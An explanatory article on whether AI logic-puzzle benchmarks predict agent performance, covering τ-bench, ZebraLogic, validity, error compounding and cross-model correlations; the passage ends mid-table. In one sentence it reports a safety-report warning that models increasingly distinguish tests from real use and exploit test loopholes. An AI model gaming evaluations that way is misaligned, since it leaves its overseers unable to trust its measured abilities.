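# Logic puzzles and real-world agent tasks as tests of AI reasoning

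## Puzzle tests, agent tests and what it means for one to predict the other

A language model is a program that produces text. Researchers usually measure what a model can do with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Many of the best-known reasoning benchmarks are puzzle tests, in which the question contains everything the solver needs and exactly one answer is correct. Companies increasingly use the same models as agents. An agent is a language model that pursues a goal in repeated steps. At each step it calls a tool, such as a search function or a command that edits a file, reads the result, and chooses what to do next. An agent task is one that a model completes this way, for example in a code repository, on a website or in a customer database. Agent-based evaluation means judging models by what they achieve on such tasks.

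Anyone choosing a model for agent work would like to know whether models that solve more logic puzzles also tend to do better on agent tasks, such as handling refunds. It helps to work through one problem of each kind first.

### A puzzle and a refund

Knights-and-knaves puzzles are set on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, uses them as one of its representative logic tests. In a small example, Ada says that Ben and Cora are both knaves, Ben says that Cora is a knave, and Cora says that Ada is a knave. The solver must work out who is a knight and who is a knave.

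Suppose Ada is a knight. Then her statement is true, and Ben and Cora are both knaves. But that means Ben, a knave, told the truth when he called Cora a knave, which no knave can do. So Ada is a knave. Cora said that Ada is a knave, so Cora is a knight. Ben's claim about Cora is therefore false, and he is a knave. Ada's claim that both are knaves must also be false, and it is, because Cora is a knight. The solver made an assumption, found that it led to a contradiction, rejected it and deduced the rest.

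*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on simulated customer service, with 50 tasks at an airline and 115 at an online shop. The agent gets a written policy and a set of tools, and it can reach the company's database only through those tools. A second language model plays the customer. Later tests of this type keep the same parts (*Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, 2026). The traveller in the refund example below is fictional, but the rules come from the τ-bench airline policy.

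A traveller asks to cancel a trip for a refund and mentions having bought insurance, but gives no reason for cancelling. The agent asks for the user ID and reservation number and looks up the booking. It is an insured economy ticket, bought nine days ago, and no leg has been flown. The records also show the passengers, the bags, the payment card and a gold membership. The policy allows an agent to cancel any booking within 24 hours of purchase, or later if the airline has cancelled the flight. Agents can always cancel business tickets. In all other cases, an economy traveller must have insurance and a reason it covers, which means health or weather.

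The booking is too old for the 24-hour rule, the airline has not cancelled the flight, and the ticket is not business class. Only the insurance could still allow a cancellation, and that depends on the traveller's reason, which is not in the database, so the agent has to ask. If the traveller says a doctor has forbidden flying, the agent should describe the cancellation, wait for an explicit yes and call the cancellation tool. If the traveller says a meeting has moved, the agent should refuse to cancel. The tool does not check any of these conditions and will cancel the booking in either case.

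At the end, a program compares the database with the one correct end state, and the agent succeeds only if they match. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) highlights this rule in its description of the test. The rule makes scoring easy and objective, but an agent that guessed the reason instead of asking for it would still pass if the guess was right. Yao and colleagues concede a similar problem with agents that act without the customer's confirmation.

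The main deduction in the refund case is the same kind as the one about the islanders. In both, the solver uses rules to eliminate cases and sees what is left. A paragraph containing the policy, the booking and the doctor's advice, followed by the question of whether a refund is due, would be a logic puzzle, probably an easier one than Ada's.

Most of the agent's work lies outside that paragraph, however. It has to find the facts, some from the database and one from the traveller. It has to judge which facts matter. Gold membership, for example, doesn't affect whether the agent may cancel under this policy, though it looks relevant to a refund. The agent also needs some background knowledge, since the policy doesn't spell out that a doctor's ban on flying is a health reason. Then it has to act on the right reservation, and only after the traveller agrees. A wrong assumption about Ada can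 be fixed by redoing a few lines of working, but the agent has to notice its mistakes in time because τ-bench has no tool for undoing a cancellation.

Yao and colleagues categorized 36 failures on the shop tasks by GPT-4o, the strongest model they tested. In 55% of them, the agent put a wrong detail into a tool call or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In 25% it took the wrong kind of action, usually by overlooking a rule, and in 19% it finished only part of a request. GPT-4o is long out of date, and so are the proportions, but the categories are still useful. The categories do not separate neatly into logic and everything else. For example, one of the wrong details was the choice of a replacement lamp, and finding the only lamp in stock that fits a customer's wishes is a small logic puzzle.

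The same paper also reports results for the agent without the policy. GPT-4o's success rate on the shop tasks fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so common sense was enough for most of the tasks it had solved. On the airline tasks, whose rules nobody could guess, its success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8%.

### Content and form

The two problems differ in both content and form. One is about imaginary islanders, and the other is about tickets and insurance. They also differ in whether the setting is static or interactive. In a static setting, the model receives all the facts at once and answers. In an interactive setting, it must obtain facts or change the state of its environment before it can succeed. People often describe the gap between the two problems as one between abstract and realistic tests, which conflates these differences. Content and form can vary independently, as recombining the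 two examples shows.

| | Static form | Interactive form |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract content | The question contains all three islanders' statements | The solver questions the islanders one at a time and decides when it knows enough |
| Real-world content | One paragraph contains the policy, the booking and the reason for cancelling | The agent looks up the booking, asks for the reason, and cancels or refuses |

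Studies of the link between puzzles and agent work change the content of the task, its form, or both. Rewriting a logic puzzle as an office scheduling problem changes only the content, while holding back clues until the model asks for them changes the form. Comparing models' scores on a puzzle test with their scores on τ-bench involves both changes at once, so if the two sets of scores disagree, the comparison alone is not enough to tell which difference is responsible.

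Interactive tests also involve a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions during the test, and the score depends partly on this software. Yao and colleagues ran the same models with their native format for calling tools and with a prompt that asked for each action as ordinary text. The strongest models consistently did better with the native format. One remedy is to use the same harness for every model. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) describes a run that did this with a small agent program on SWE-bench, a set of real coding problems from open-source projects.

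### From puzzle sets to agent tasks

Tests of machine reasoning began with short texts. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) starts its survey with a 2005 challenge in which a program had to decide whether a sentence follows from a short passage. Later designers wanted longer chains of inference and tighter control over difficulty. RuleTaker (2021) generated simple English sentences from formal logic, GSM8K (2021) used school mathematics problems, and FrontierMath (2024) moved to research-level mathematics. Logic puzzles and grid puzzles such as ARC-AGI appeared in the same period. In all of these tests, the model receives the whole problem and returns an answer.

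τ-bench came out of a complaint about the agent tests of its day, most of which still handed the agent all the information at the start. A successor, τ²-Bench, added technical-support tasks for a telecom company in which the customer has tools as well, so that, as *MUA-RL* (2025) explains, both sides can act. By April 2026 such tests had moved to the front of the shop window. When Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its leading results included τ²-Bench Telecom and Terminal-Bench Hard, a test of work at a computer's command line. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) introduces the model as one for "complex, real-world work".

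The shift happened partly because models became too good at many of the puzzles. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,000 logic-grid puzzles, each with a row of houses and clues such as "the cook lives directly left of the milk drinker". With N houses and M attributes (name, drink, hobby and so on), there are (N!)^M ways to fill the grid, which is 216 for a three-by-three puzzle and about 10^17 for a six-by-six. A program makes each puzzle by choosing a random solution, listing clues that are true of it, and deleting clues as long as a solver confirms that only one solution remains.

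In early 2025 the best model, OpenAI's o1, solved 81.0% of the puzzles. The best model that did not write out long reasoning before answering solved 36.2% overall and 1% of the largest puzzles. By September 2025 the seven models in *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company Meituan, all scored between 90.9% and 97.5%. In November 2026 *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026) still listed 91.7% as the top score on the official leaderboard, a figure that reflects the leaderboard's poor upkeep more than the models' ability. A model paired with a conventional puzzle-solving program reached 97.9%. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026), newer models wrote programs for such a solver, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 94% of a sample of 100 puzzles. Skaisgiris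 and colleagues have since built 400 larger puzzles, the biggest with around 10^46 possible grids.

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Arkoudas and Batzoglou note that such a test can still separate the other models if only the top two or three approach 95%, but that it becomes obsolete when most models pass 90%. The seven scores in the LongCat report fit the description of an obsolete test. The logical-reasoning questions of the American law-school admission test are in a similar position. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), three models from 2025 got between 90% and 98% of them right.

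Puzzle tests can still be difficult for AI models, even though some have become saturated. On the hard level of one task in *PetriBench* (2026), an abstract puzzle set, Grok 4.6 scored 76.8%, Claude Opus 5 scored 54.8% and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 4.5%, each at its best setting.

High scores can also come from contamination, the presence of test problems or close copies of them in a model's training data. Generating puzzles by program guards against exact copies but offers less protection when the format is familiar. Liang, Wan and colleagues (2026) argue in *HardcoreLogic* that models that have seen many standard Sudokus can learn solution patterns that fit only the standard form. Every model they tested did worse on altered puzzles.

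### What it takes for one test to predict another

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies long-established terms from psychology to language models in a review of 445 benchmarks. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is claimed to measure. ZebraLogic, for instance, requires answers in a particular data format, so a model that reasons well but formats badly loses points for something other than logic. Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts performance on something outside the test. Ecological validity is the degree to which the test resembles the conditions of real use. The paper treats these last two as aspects of construct validity in a broad sense, but it is useful to separate them because a test can have one without the other. An eye chart looks nothing like a road, yet someone who cannot read it is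 likely to drive badly. τ-bench resembles real work much more than ZebraLogic does, but whether its scores predict performance at work is still unknown.

The usual measure of predictive validity across models is a rank correlation, a number from -1 to 1 that describes how similarly two tests rank the same models. Identical rankings give 1, exactly reversed rankings give -1, and unrelated rankings give a value around 0. The table shows percentage scores for five models from the LongCat report.

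| Model | ZebraLogic | Rank | τ²-Bench Telecom | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 97.5 | 1 | 47.3 | 3 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.1 | 2 | 23.7 | 5 | 9 |
| o3 | 94.3 | 3 | 67.5 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 92.7 | 4 | 96.7 | 1 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4 | 5 | 38.3 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 24. Spearman's formula multiplies that sum by 6, divides by n(n² - 1), where n is the number of models, and subtracts the result from 1. Here that gives 1 - 144/120, or -0.2. Taken at face value, this means models that are better at logic grids tend to be slightly worse at telecom support.

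The correlation is unreliable. The puzzle scores all lie within about five points of each other, while the agent scores range over more than seventy. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are 0.3 points apart on ZebraLogic, or three puzzles in a thousand, and swapping their places would lower the correlation to -0.5. GPT-5's agent score also comes from an outside report, which may have used a different harness.

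The LongCat report also has results for Sudoku-Bench, a much harder puzzle test, on which o3 scored 70%, GPT-5 63%, and the other three models 2% or less. Its correlation with the same telecom scores is 0.8. This figure is fragile too, since the order of three models near zero means very little, but the sign changed only because one puzzle test was swapped for another. Five models are far too few in any case, because only a perfect match or a perfect reversal of their order would pass the usual 5% threshold for ruling out chance. A rank correlation also doesn't measure how well the models did. Two tests could rank them identically even if the top model mishandled a third of the refunds.

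## The arguments for and against testing reasoning in isolation

Five models are too few to show whether puzzle scores predict performance on agent tasks. Much of the debate is instead about what each kind of test includes and omits.

### Why many evaluators want agent tests

An agent has to do many things that a logic puzzle doesn't require, as the refund example showed. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) complain in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* that many evaluations assume a "clean interface", where the rules are clear and stay the same, the tools work, and there is a single explicit goal. A real agent bringing supplies to a hospital room may have to work out that quiet hours apply or that it needs permission to enter.

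Pezeshkpour and Hruschka built a grid game in which the agent must collect three keys and leave through a door. The agent sees only a small window of the grid, and some of what it sees is wrong. Its moves sometimes fail, hazards spread, and some tiles follow rules that it can discover only by trying them. On the smallest grid, Qwen3 won 2% of its games and the other four models won between 34% and 50%. The ranking of those four changed from one grid size to the next, which they attribute to differences in strategy. Chance could explain most of these changes, since each model played only 50 games per size, which gives a score of 40% a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

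The game has no customers or tickets, so the complaint about clean interfaces is more about the form of puzzle tests than their content. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI grid puzzles, has also turned to interactive games that are still abstract to test how models explore.

Other critics ask whether test designers have made clear what they are measuring. Bean and colleagues studied this in their review of 445 benchmarks. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, for benchmarks of language models. They used a language model to help narrow the 2,189 results to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers sorted these by hand and answered 21 questions about each of the 445 that qualified.

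Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the ability they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about two benchmarks in five had a widely accepted definition. Just over half of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

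These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They also cover benchmarks of every kind, so they aren't evidence that agent tests have better definitions than puzzle tests. In fact, the review gives "agentic capabilities" as an example of an ability with many parts, including recognizing what a user wants and producing structured output.

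Testing models on exams written for people drew criticism earlier. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the American bar exam. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* that lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions. They argued that the bar exam gives too much weight to subject knowledge, where language models are strong, and too little to practical skills, which are harder to test in a standard way. A model that has seen thousands of similar questions can also get by with shallower reasoning than a human candidate needs. They wanted studies of models doing professionals' real tasks and of professionals working with AI tools.

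The New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* reports a similar point from the researcher Eric Martínez. Compared with practising lawyers, GPT-4 did particularly badly on the essays, which are closer to a lawyer's daily work. GPT-4's weaknesses are weak evidence about current models, but the objection to the exam's content still holds. It applies more to exams than to logic puzzles, because puzzles need hardly any subject knowledge.

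Shunyu Yao, first author of τ-bench, complained more broadly in the 2025 essay *The Second Half* that AI had beaten the world champions at chess and Go and most people on the bar exam, yet the economy had hardly changed. Yao calls this the "utility problem" and blames it on basic differences between tests and real use. For example, most tests run automatically from start to finish, whereas a customer does not send one enormous message and wait ten minutes for everything to be settled. Evaluators also treat the tasks in a test as independent and average the results. A software engineer gets faster at fixing a codebase with each repair, but an agent that takes 500 separate coding tasks cannot show this kind of learning.

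That last criticism applies to SWE-bench as much as to ZebraLogic. The argument from the economy is also weaker than it looks, because even new technology that works well takes time to spread through companies.

The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. Bengio and colleagues write that tests often seem to overstate usefulness because they miss the complexity of real tasks. They also warn that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in them. More realistic tasks may make a test harder to recognize, but an agent with tools has more loopholes to exploit than a model that only answers questions.

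Narayanan and Kapoor now see limits in agent benchmarks too. With 15 co-authors, they set out their current view in a 2026 essay (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*). It arranges evaluations on five levels:

1. question-and-answer tests
2. open-ended chat tests
3. agent benchmarks that check only the outcome
4. agent benchmarks whose evaluators also read the record of what the agent did
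5. "open-world" evaluations, which are long tasks in real settings with no automatic grading

Their main argument is that any task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train on, so developers can push up scores on agent benchmarks just as they can on puzzles. Benchmarks can also make agents look worse than they are, for example when a website blocks an agent with a test meant to keep out bots. In the group's first open-world trial, an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. It made two errors, one of which required a human to step in.

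A writer at Epoch AI, a research group, welcomed the project and cited the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad as a precedent, because its official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as students' solutions. Other researchers would keep benchmarks but rank them by predictive validity.

### How small errors add up over many steps

There is also a mathematical argument for testing agents on long tasks. Suppose a task takes n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the task. The agent succeeds with probability p^n, so it succeeds half the time when n = ln(0.5)/ln(p).

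| Accuracy per step (p) | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 693 steps |

When p is close to 1, the length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so an agent with a tenth of the errors can handle tasks ten times as long. On a test with 1,000 questions, the agents in the last two rows of the table would score 990 and 999. Most people would call that test saturated and the two agents equal, and a few mistakes in the answer key could hide the difference.

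Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. The organization METR had found that the length of tasks AI agents can complete was doubling about every seven months. Under the formula, doubling task length from one step to two requires per-step accuracy to rise from 50% to 71%, while doubling it from 64 steps to 128 requires a rise from only 98.9% to 99.5%. Steady doubling in task length would therefore look like a flattening curve on a test of single steps.

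Puzzle tests could still rank models correctly if they measured p precisely enough, because in the formula a model with a higher p can always complete a longer task. A test of short, easy problems cannot measure p that precisely, but a longer puzzle might, without involving an agent.

Sinha and colleagues built a test of this type. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from -99 to 99, then a list of words, and has to add up their values. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add 2,176 values in one go, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120. If the error rate were constant and errors were independent, these lengths would imply accuracies per step of 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81%. A difference of less than a fifth of a percentage point per step would then let GPT-5 add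 about 18 times as many values as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sinha and colleagues caution that doing well on their test is necessary for long real-world tasks but not sufficient.

The assumption that accuracy stays constant does not always hold. In another version of the test, each model received one word per turn and kept a running total, without writing out any reasoning. Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven models tested, was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. Its average accuracy over those turns was therefore at most about 95.5%.

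To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. The more errors there were, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Very large models handled a long, correct history well, but they also got worse when it contained errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Most leading models now reason this way, so earlier errors may be less likely to cause later ones, though an adding exercise isn't enough to show that for real work.

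*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, concludes that failures increase more than proportionally with task length. This alone does not show that accuracy falls during a task, since the chance of completing n steps, p^n, drops steeply even when the accuracy at each step, p, is constant. Stronger evidence comes from web agents that completed 40–50% of short tasks but fewer than 10% when the same tasks came inside a longer history of interaction. The agents often lost track of the goal and repeated themselves. These scores are from 2025 and current agents would probably do better, but the comparison is still useful because it holds the task fixed, unlike most comparisons of short and long tasks.

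Errors can also cluster in particular tasks. In an old τ-bench result recounted by the AI company TinyFish, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of the shop tasks in a single try. Eight independent tries at that rate would all succeed only about 2% of the time (0.61^8), but GPT-4o succeeded in all eight tries on just under a quarter of the tasks. It evidently succeeded consistently on some tasks and failed consistently on others.

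Whether an agent's errors are clustered makes a large difference to how many long jobs it completes without a mistake. For example, two agents might both get 99% of steps right on average. If the first makes its errors at random, it completes 37% of 100-step jobs without a mistake. If the second makes all its errors in one job out of ten, where it gets a tenth of the steps wrong, it completes 90% without a mistake. Both agents would get the same score on a test of single steps.

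The most important assumption may be that a single mistake fails the whole task. An agent that runs a program and sees an error message can often fix the problem. Suppose an agent is right on 99% of steps and repairs nine out of every ten mistakes in time to prevent harm. Ignoring the extra steps that repairs take, its 50% length rises from 69 steps to 693, the same as for an agent that is right on 99.9% of steps and never repairs anything. If it repaired 19 out of 20, its 50% length would be about twice the other agent's, even though the other agent would still score higher on a test of single steps.

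Unlike the simple compounding of errors, the ability to repair them is therefore a reason to expect puzzle tests and agent tests to rank models differently. How much repair matters depends on the task. Programmers can usually undo a change to a file, but an agent on τ-bench cannot restore a booking it has cancelled.

### What isolated tests do better

Sinha and colleagues could plant errors in a model's history because they controlled everything the model saw. An evaluator who watches an agent deal with real customers can't rerun the same interaction with one fact changed. When the agent fails, the cause could be its reasoning, a misleading search result, a badly described tool or an unclear customer request.

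Isolated tests are also cheap. A program can generate thousands of new logic puzzles with answers a computer can check, for almost nothing. By contrast, the App Store trial cost about $1,000, mostly for checking the app's status, and Kapoor and colleagues put the cost of an Anthropic experiment in which agents wrote a C compiler at around $20,000. They acknowledge that trials like these have a sample size of one and are hard to reproduce.

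Memorized knowledge also helps less when reasoning is tested in isolation. Arkoudas and Batzoglou give the example of asking whether the points of a network can be colored with two colors so that no two connected points match. A model that has memorized the relevant theorem only has to look for a loop with an odd number of points, so a correct answer may reflect knowledge more than reasoning. They designed ProofGrid, a set of tasks in abstract logic, to avoid such shortcuts. GPT-4.1 scored 87.6% on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, but 35% on one of ProofGrid's proof-writing tasks. DeepSeek 3.1 scored 91.5% and 49% on the same two tests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91% and 94%.

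Arkoudas and Batzoglou also think that abstract tests may be better guides to real use. OpenAI's o4-mini got 99.5% on a well-known mathematics competition but usually came in the bottom half of 24 models on ProofGrid. They say this fits the experience of users who find that models with impressive benchmark scores often do poorly on hard reasoning tasks. Confirming that abstract tests are better guides would require scores on those tasks. GPT-4o's success on the τ-bench shop tasks without the policy showed that agent tests don't remove the influence of knowledge.

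Testing reasoning in isolation is most useful for diagnosis. *LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) splits logical reasoning into three skills, including judging validity and symbolizing. Judging validity means deciding which of six possible conclusions must follow from some premises. Symbolizing means translating a sentence into a logical formula. For example, "All raths are uffish" becomes "for every x, if x is a rath, then x is uffish".

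The third skill is building a countermodel, a small imaginary world that shows an argument to be invalid. One countermodel to the argument "All raths are uffish, and Zindle is uffish, so Zindle is a rath" is a world with only two creatures, both uffish. One is a rath, and the other is Zindle, who is not. Both premises are true in this world, but the conclusion is false.

A person who judges validity carefully needs something like the skills of symbolizing and building countermodels, to see the structure of the sentences and to check for counterexamples. GPT-4o scored 86.3% on validity but only 10.0% on countermodels, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 95.2% and 13.3%. Symbolizing was also weak, though less so, averaging about 70% across all ten models. Nearly three quarters of the failed countermodels had the correct structure but did not refute the argument, so formatting was not the main problem.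 Validity scores alone would not have shown these weaknesses. An evaluator would need the symbolizing score to choose a model for turning a company's written rules into a form that software can check.

The weaknesses were typical of models without special training in reasoning. OpenAI's o3, which has that training, scored 98.8% on validity, 98.7% on countermodels and 95.3% on symbolizing. Rabern and colleagues also wrote the validity and symbolizing problems in nonsense words, as in the rath example, to see whether models relied on the meanings of ordinary words. Average scores differed from those in plain English by less than two percentage points. Agent tasks rarely allow such a clean comparison.

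This kind of diagnosis fits Bean and colleagues' recommendation to measure the parts of a complex ability separately. They also advise testing incidental demands, such as a strict answer format, on their own, so that evaluators can tell whether a model failed at those or at the ability in question. Agent tasks combine many such demands.

But measuring a model's skills separately does not tell an evaluator how well the model will combine them. Rabern and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on two skills that judging validity seems to require, using 100,000 symbolizing problems and 100,000 countermodel problems. Its symbolizing score rose from 8.3% to 95.7% and its countermodel score from 0% to 22.7%, but its validity score fell from 36.7% to 21.3%. Most of the fall came from answers that never reached a conclusion, because the model carried over the answer style of its training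 problems. When it did reach one, it was about as accurate as before.

Albayaydh and colleagues describe a similar gap in agents. On TravelPlanner, a test of planning trips under many constraints, GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan only 0.6% of the time, although it met individual constraints far more often. GPT-4 is now a very old model, and later systems did much better when outside programs checked their plans. But the evaluator still had to test whole plans to find this gap.

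### A comparison with hiring

Employers face a similar choice when they assess job applicants, between a test of general mental ability, which is cheap and abstract, and a work sample, in which the applicant does part of the job. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter reviewed 85 years of research on hiring methods and estimated that ability tests correlated with job performance at 0.51 and work samples at 0.54. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues revised these estimates down to 0.31 and 0.33.

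Much of the drop for ability tests comes from a statistical correction. Employers observe the job performance only of people they hire. If they hire only high scorers, those people's scores lie close together, and the correlation between scores and performance is lower than it would be among all applicants. Researchers raise the estimate to adjust for this, but Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier reviews had often raised it too far.

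The same effect can occur with AI. The LongCat comparison in the previous section included only strong models with similar ZebraLogic scores. A puzzle test could be a good guide for comparing models across the full range but almost useless for choosing among the top few.

In both sets of estimates, the abstract test predicts job performance nearly as well as the realistic one. That is encouraging for puzzle tests, but it may not carry over to AI, for several reasons. Schmidt and Hunter argued that ability tests work because quick learners pick up the knowledge a job requires. A language model normally does not learn from one task to the next unless its harness gives it some form of memory, which was Yao's point about the software engineer.

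Human abilities also tend to go together more predictably than those of AI systems. An employer can safely assume that an applicant who does well on a logic test can count the boxes on a shelf. Bengio and colleagues describe AI abilities as "jagged", because systems that answer expert questions in science can still fail to count the objects in a picture or recover from a basic error. Applicants may also practice with a book of sample questions, but a company can train a model on millions of puzzles in the same format as the test, which could raise its score without making it a better agent.

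Employers also rely on ability tests partly because they can't try out every applicant in the job. A company choosing an AI model can often run the same work sample hundreds of times before deciding, at least if the task is short. Finally, the hiring estimates come from many thousands of workers, while there are far fewer AI models to compare. Models from the same company often share training data and methods, so ten of them provide less evidence than ten unrelated people would.

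## Comparisons of scores across many models

A direct way to test whether puzzle scores predict agent scores is to collect both for many models and check whether models with higher puzzle scores also tend to have higher agent scores. Researchers can often use existing scores, which developers and testing firms publish for most major models. The five models from the LongCat report were a very small example of this kind of comparison.

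Larger collections usually show strong agreement between tests. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* compares 17 benchmarks in pairs and reports a median rank correlation of 0.73. Epoch AI also sorted the tests into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs within a category and 0.68 for pairs across categories, so a test's subject made only a modest difference. (The write-up swaps these two figures at one point, and also gives the number of tests as 15.) Agent tests have no category of their own, so the medians don't isolate the link between puzzles and agent tasks.

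### Old and new models in one pool

Epoch AI warns that correlations like these depend heavily on how far apart the models' release dates are. Its example is METR's test of how long a task AI can complete, which covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test, because newer models have had more computing power and better training methods. Two tests can therefore correlate strongly even if neither helps anyone choose between two models of the same age.

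An invented example shows how far this can go. Three older and three newer models take a puzzle test and an agent test.

| Model | Puzzle score | Agent score |
|---|---|---|
| Older A | 20 | 10 |
| Older B | 25 | 8 |
| Older C | 30 | 6 |
| Newer A | 80 | 60 |
| Newer B | 85 | 58 |
| Newer C | 90 | 56 |

The ordinary (Pearson) correlation uses the scores themselves instead of ranks, and measures how close the points come to a straight line. The calculation multiplies each model's difference from the average puzzle score (55) by its difference from the average agent score (33), then adds up the six products to get 4,460. Dividing this total by the square root of 5,500 × 3,766, the sums of the squared differences on each test, gives a correlation of 0.98.

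Within each generation, however, a model that scores five points higher than another on the puzzles always scores two points lower on the agent test, so the correlation is exactly -1. A company that chose among the three newer models by puzzle score would pick the one with the lowest score on the agent test.

The rank correlation for all six models is only 0.54, because ranks ignore the size of the gap between the generations. Using ranks helps less as more generations are added. With three generations in the same pattern, the rank correlation would be 0.80, and with five it would be 0.93.

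The pooled figure correctly shows that a model with a high puzzle score is likely to be a better agent than one with a low score, but in this example the release date would show the same thing.

Comparing only models of similar age removes this problem, but their scores are often close together, which weakens the correlation, as in the hiring studies. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.8 across all models, and agent scores are scattered equally widely around the trend line at every level. Among models whose puzzle scores have a standard deviation a quarter as large, the expected correlation is (0.25 × 0.8) / √(1 − 0.8² + 0.25² × 0.8²), or about 0.32. The correlation falls because puzzle scores vary less while the scatter around the trend line stays the same.

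A narrower range of scores could explain a weak correlation among leading models more easily than a clearly negative one, because narrowing the range shrinks a correlation towards zero without reversing it.

### A general factor and a smaller one

When many tests correlate, researchers often use factor analysis to see whether one underlying quantity could account for the pattern. They assume that each model has a hidden level of general capability, called the factor, and that its score on each test is this level multiplied by a weight, called the test's loading, plus a part specific to that test. If researchers put all scores on a common scale, a test's loading is the correlation between its scores and the factor. The square of the loading is the share of the variation in that test's scores that the factor accounts for. The product of two tests' loadings is the correlation that the factor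 would produce between them. Researchers choose the loadings that best reproduce the measured correlations.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, applied this method to Artificial Analysis scores for 156 models on 10 tests. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and a comparison with random data supported keeping only that one. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had the highest loading (0.943). The two agent tests, Terminal-Bench and τ²-Bench, had loadings of 0.834 and 0.818.

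If these tests had only general capability in common, their loadings would imply a correlation of about 0.71 (0.870 × 0.818) between τ²-Bench and AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with a loading of 0.870. The correlation between τ²-Bench and Terminal-Bench would be about 0.68, so the mathematics competition would predict success at customer service at least as well as another agent test does. General capability accounts for about two thirds of the variation in τ²-Bench scores (0.818² is 0.67). The remaining third could easily determine which of two models with similar general capability scores higher on τ²-Bench.

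A pool of 156 models also probably contains many pairs that differ greatly in age or size, and factor analysis does not separate the generations. It would also find a strong general factor in the scores of the six invented models above.

None of the 10 tests is a set of logic puzzles, but Haznitrama and colleagues also gave 10 models adapted versions of three psychological tests. One was Raven's matrices, in which the solver chooses which of eight options completes the pattern in a three-by-three grid of figures. The models' combined score on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks, while their score on the picture version of Raven's matrices alone correlated at 0.09.

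Difficulty reading the images may explain much of this. Qwen3-VL-235B did best on the picture version, with about 49%, while GPT-5 got about 28% and three models scored near chance. Humans average 81%. With only 10 models, a correlation of 0.09 is also compatible with a true value anywhere from about -0.6 to 0.7. The picture version did correlate at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another set of abstract puzzles, but that figure comes from six models and would fall to about 0.65 without Gemini 3 Pro. The general factor may not capture some puzzle abilities, but this is weak evidence for them.

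Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what remains in benchmark scores after general capability is removed. It uses principal component analysis, a method related to factor analysis. The method finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation among models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. The data cover benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores.

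The first component captured about half of the variance. All the weights that Epoch AI lists for it are positive, so a model that scores higher on it tends to do better on everything from science questions to coding. The second component has weights of both signs:

| Test | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
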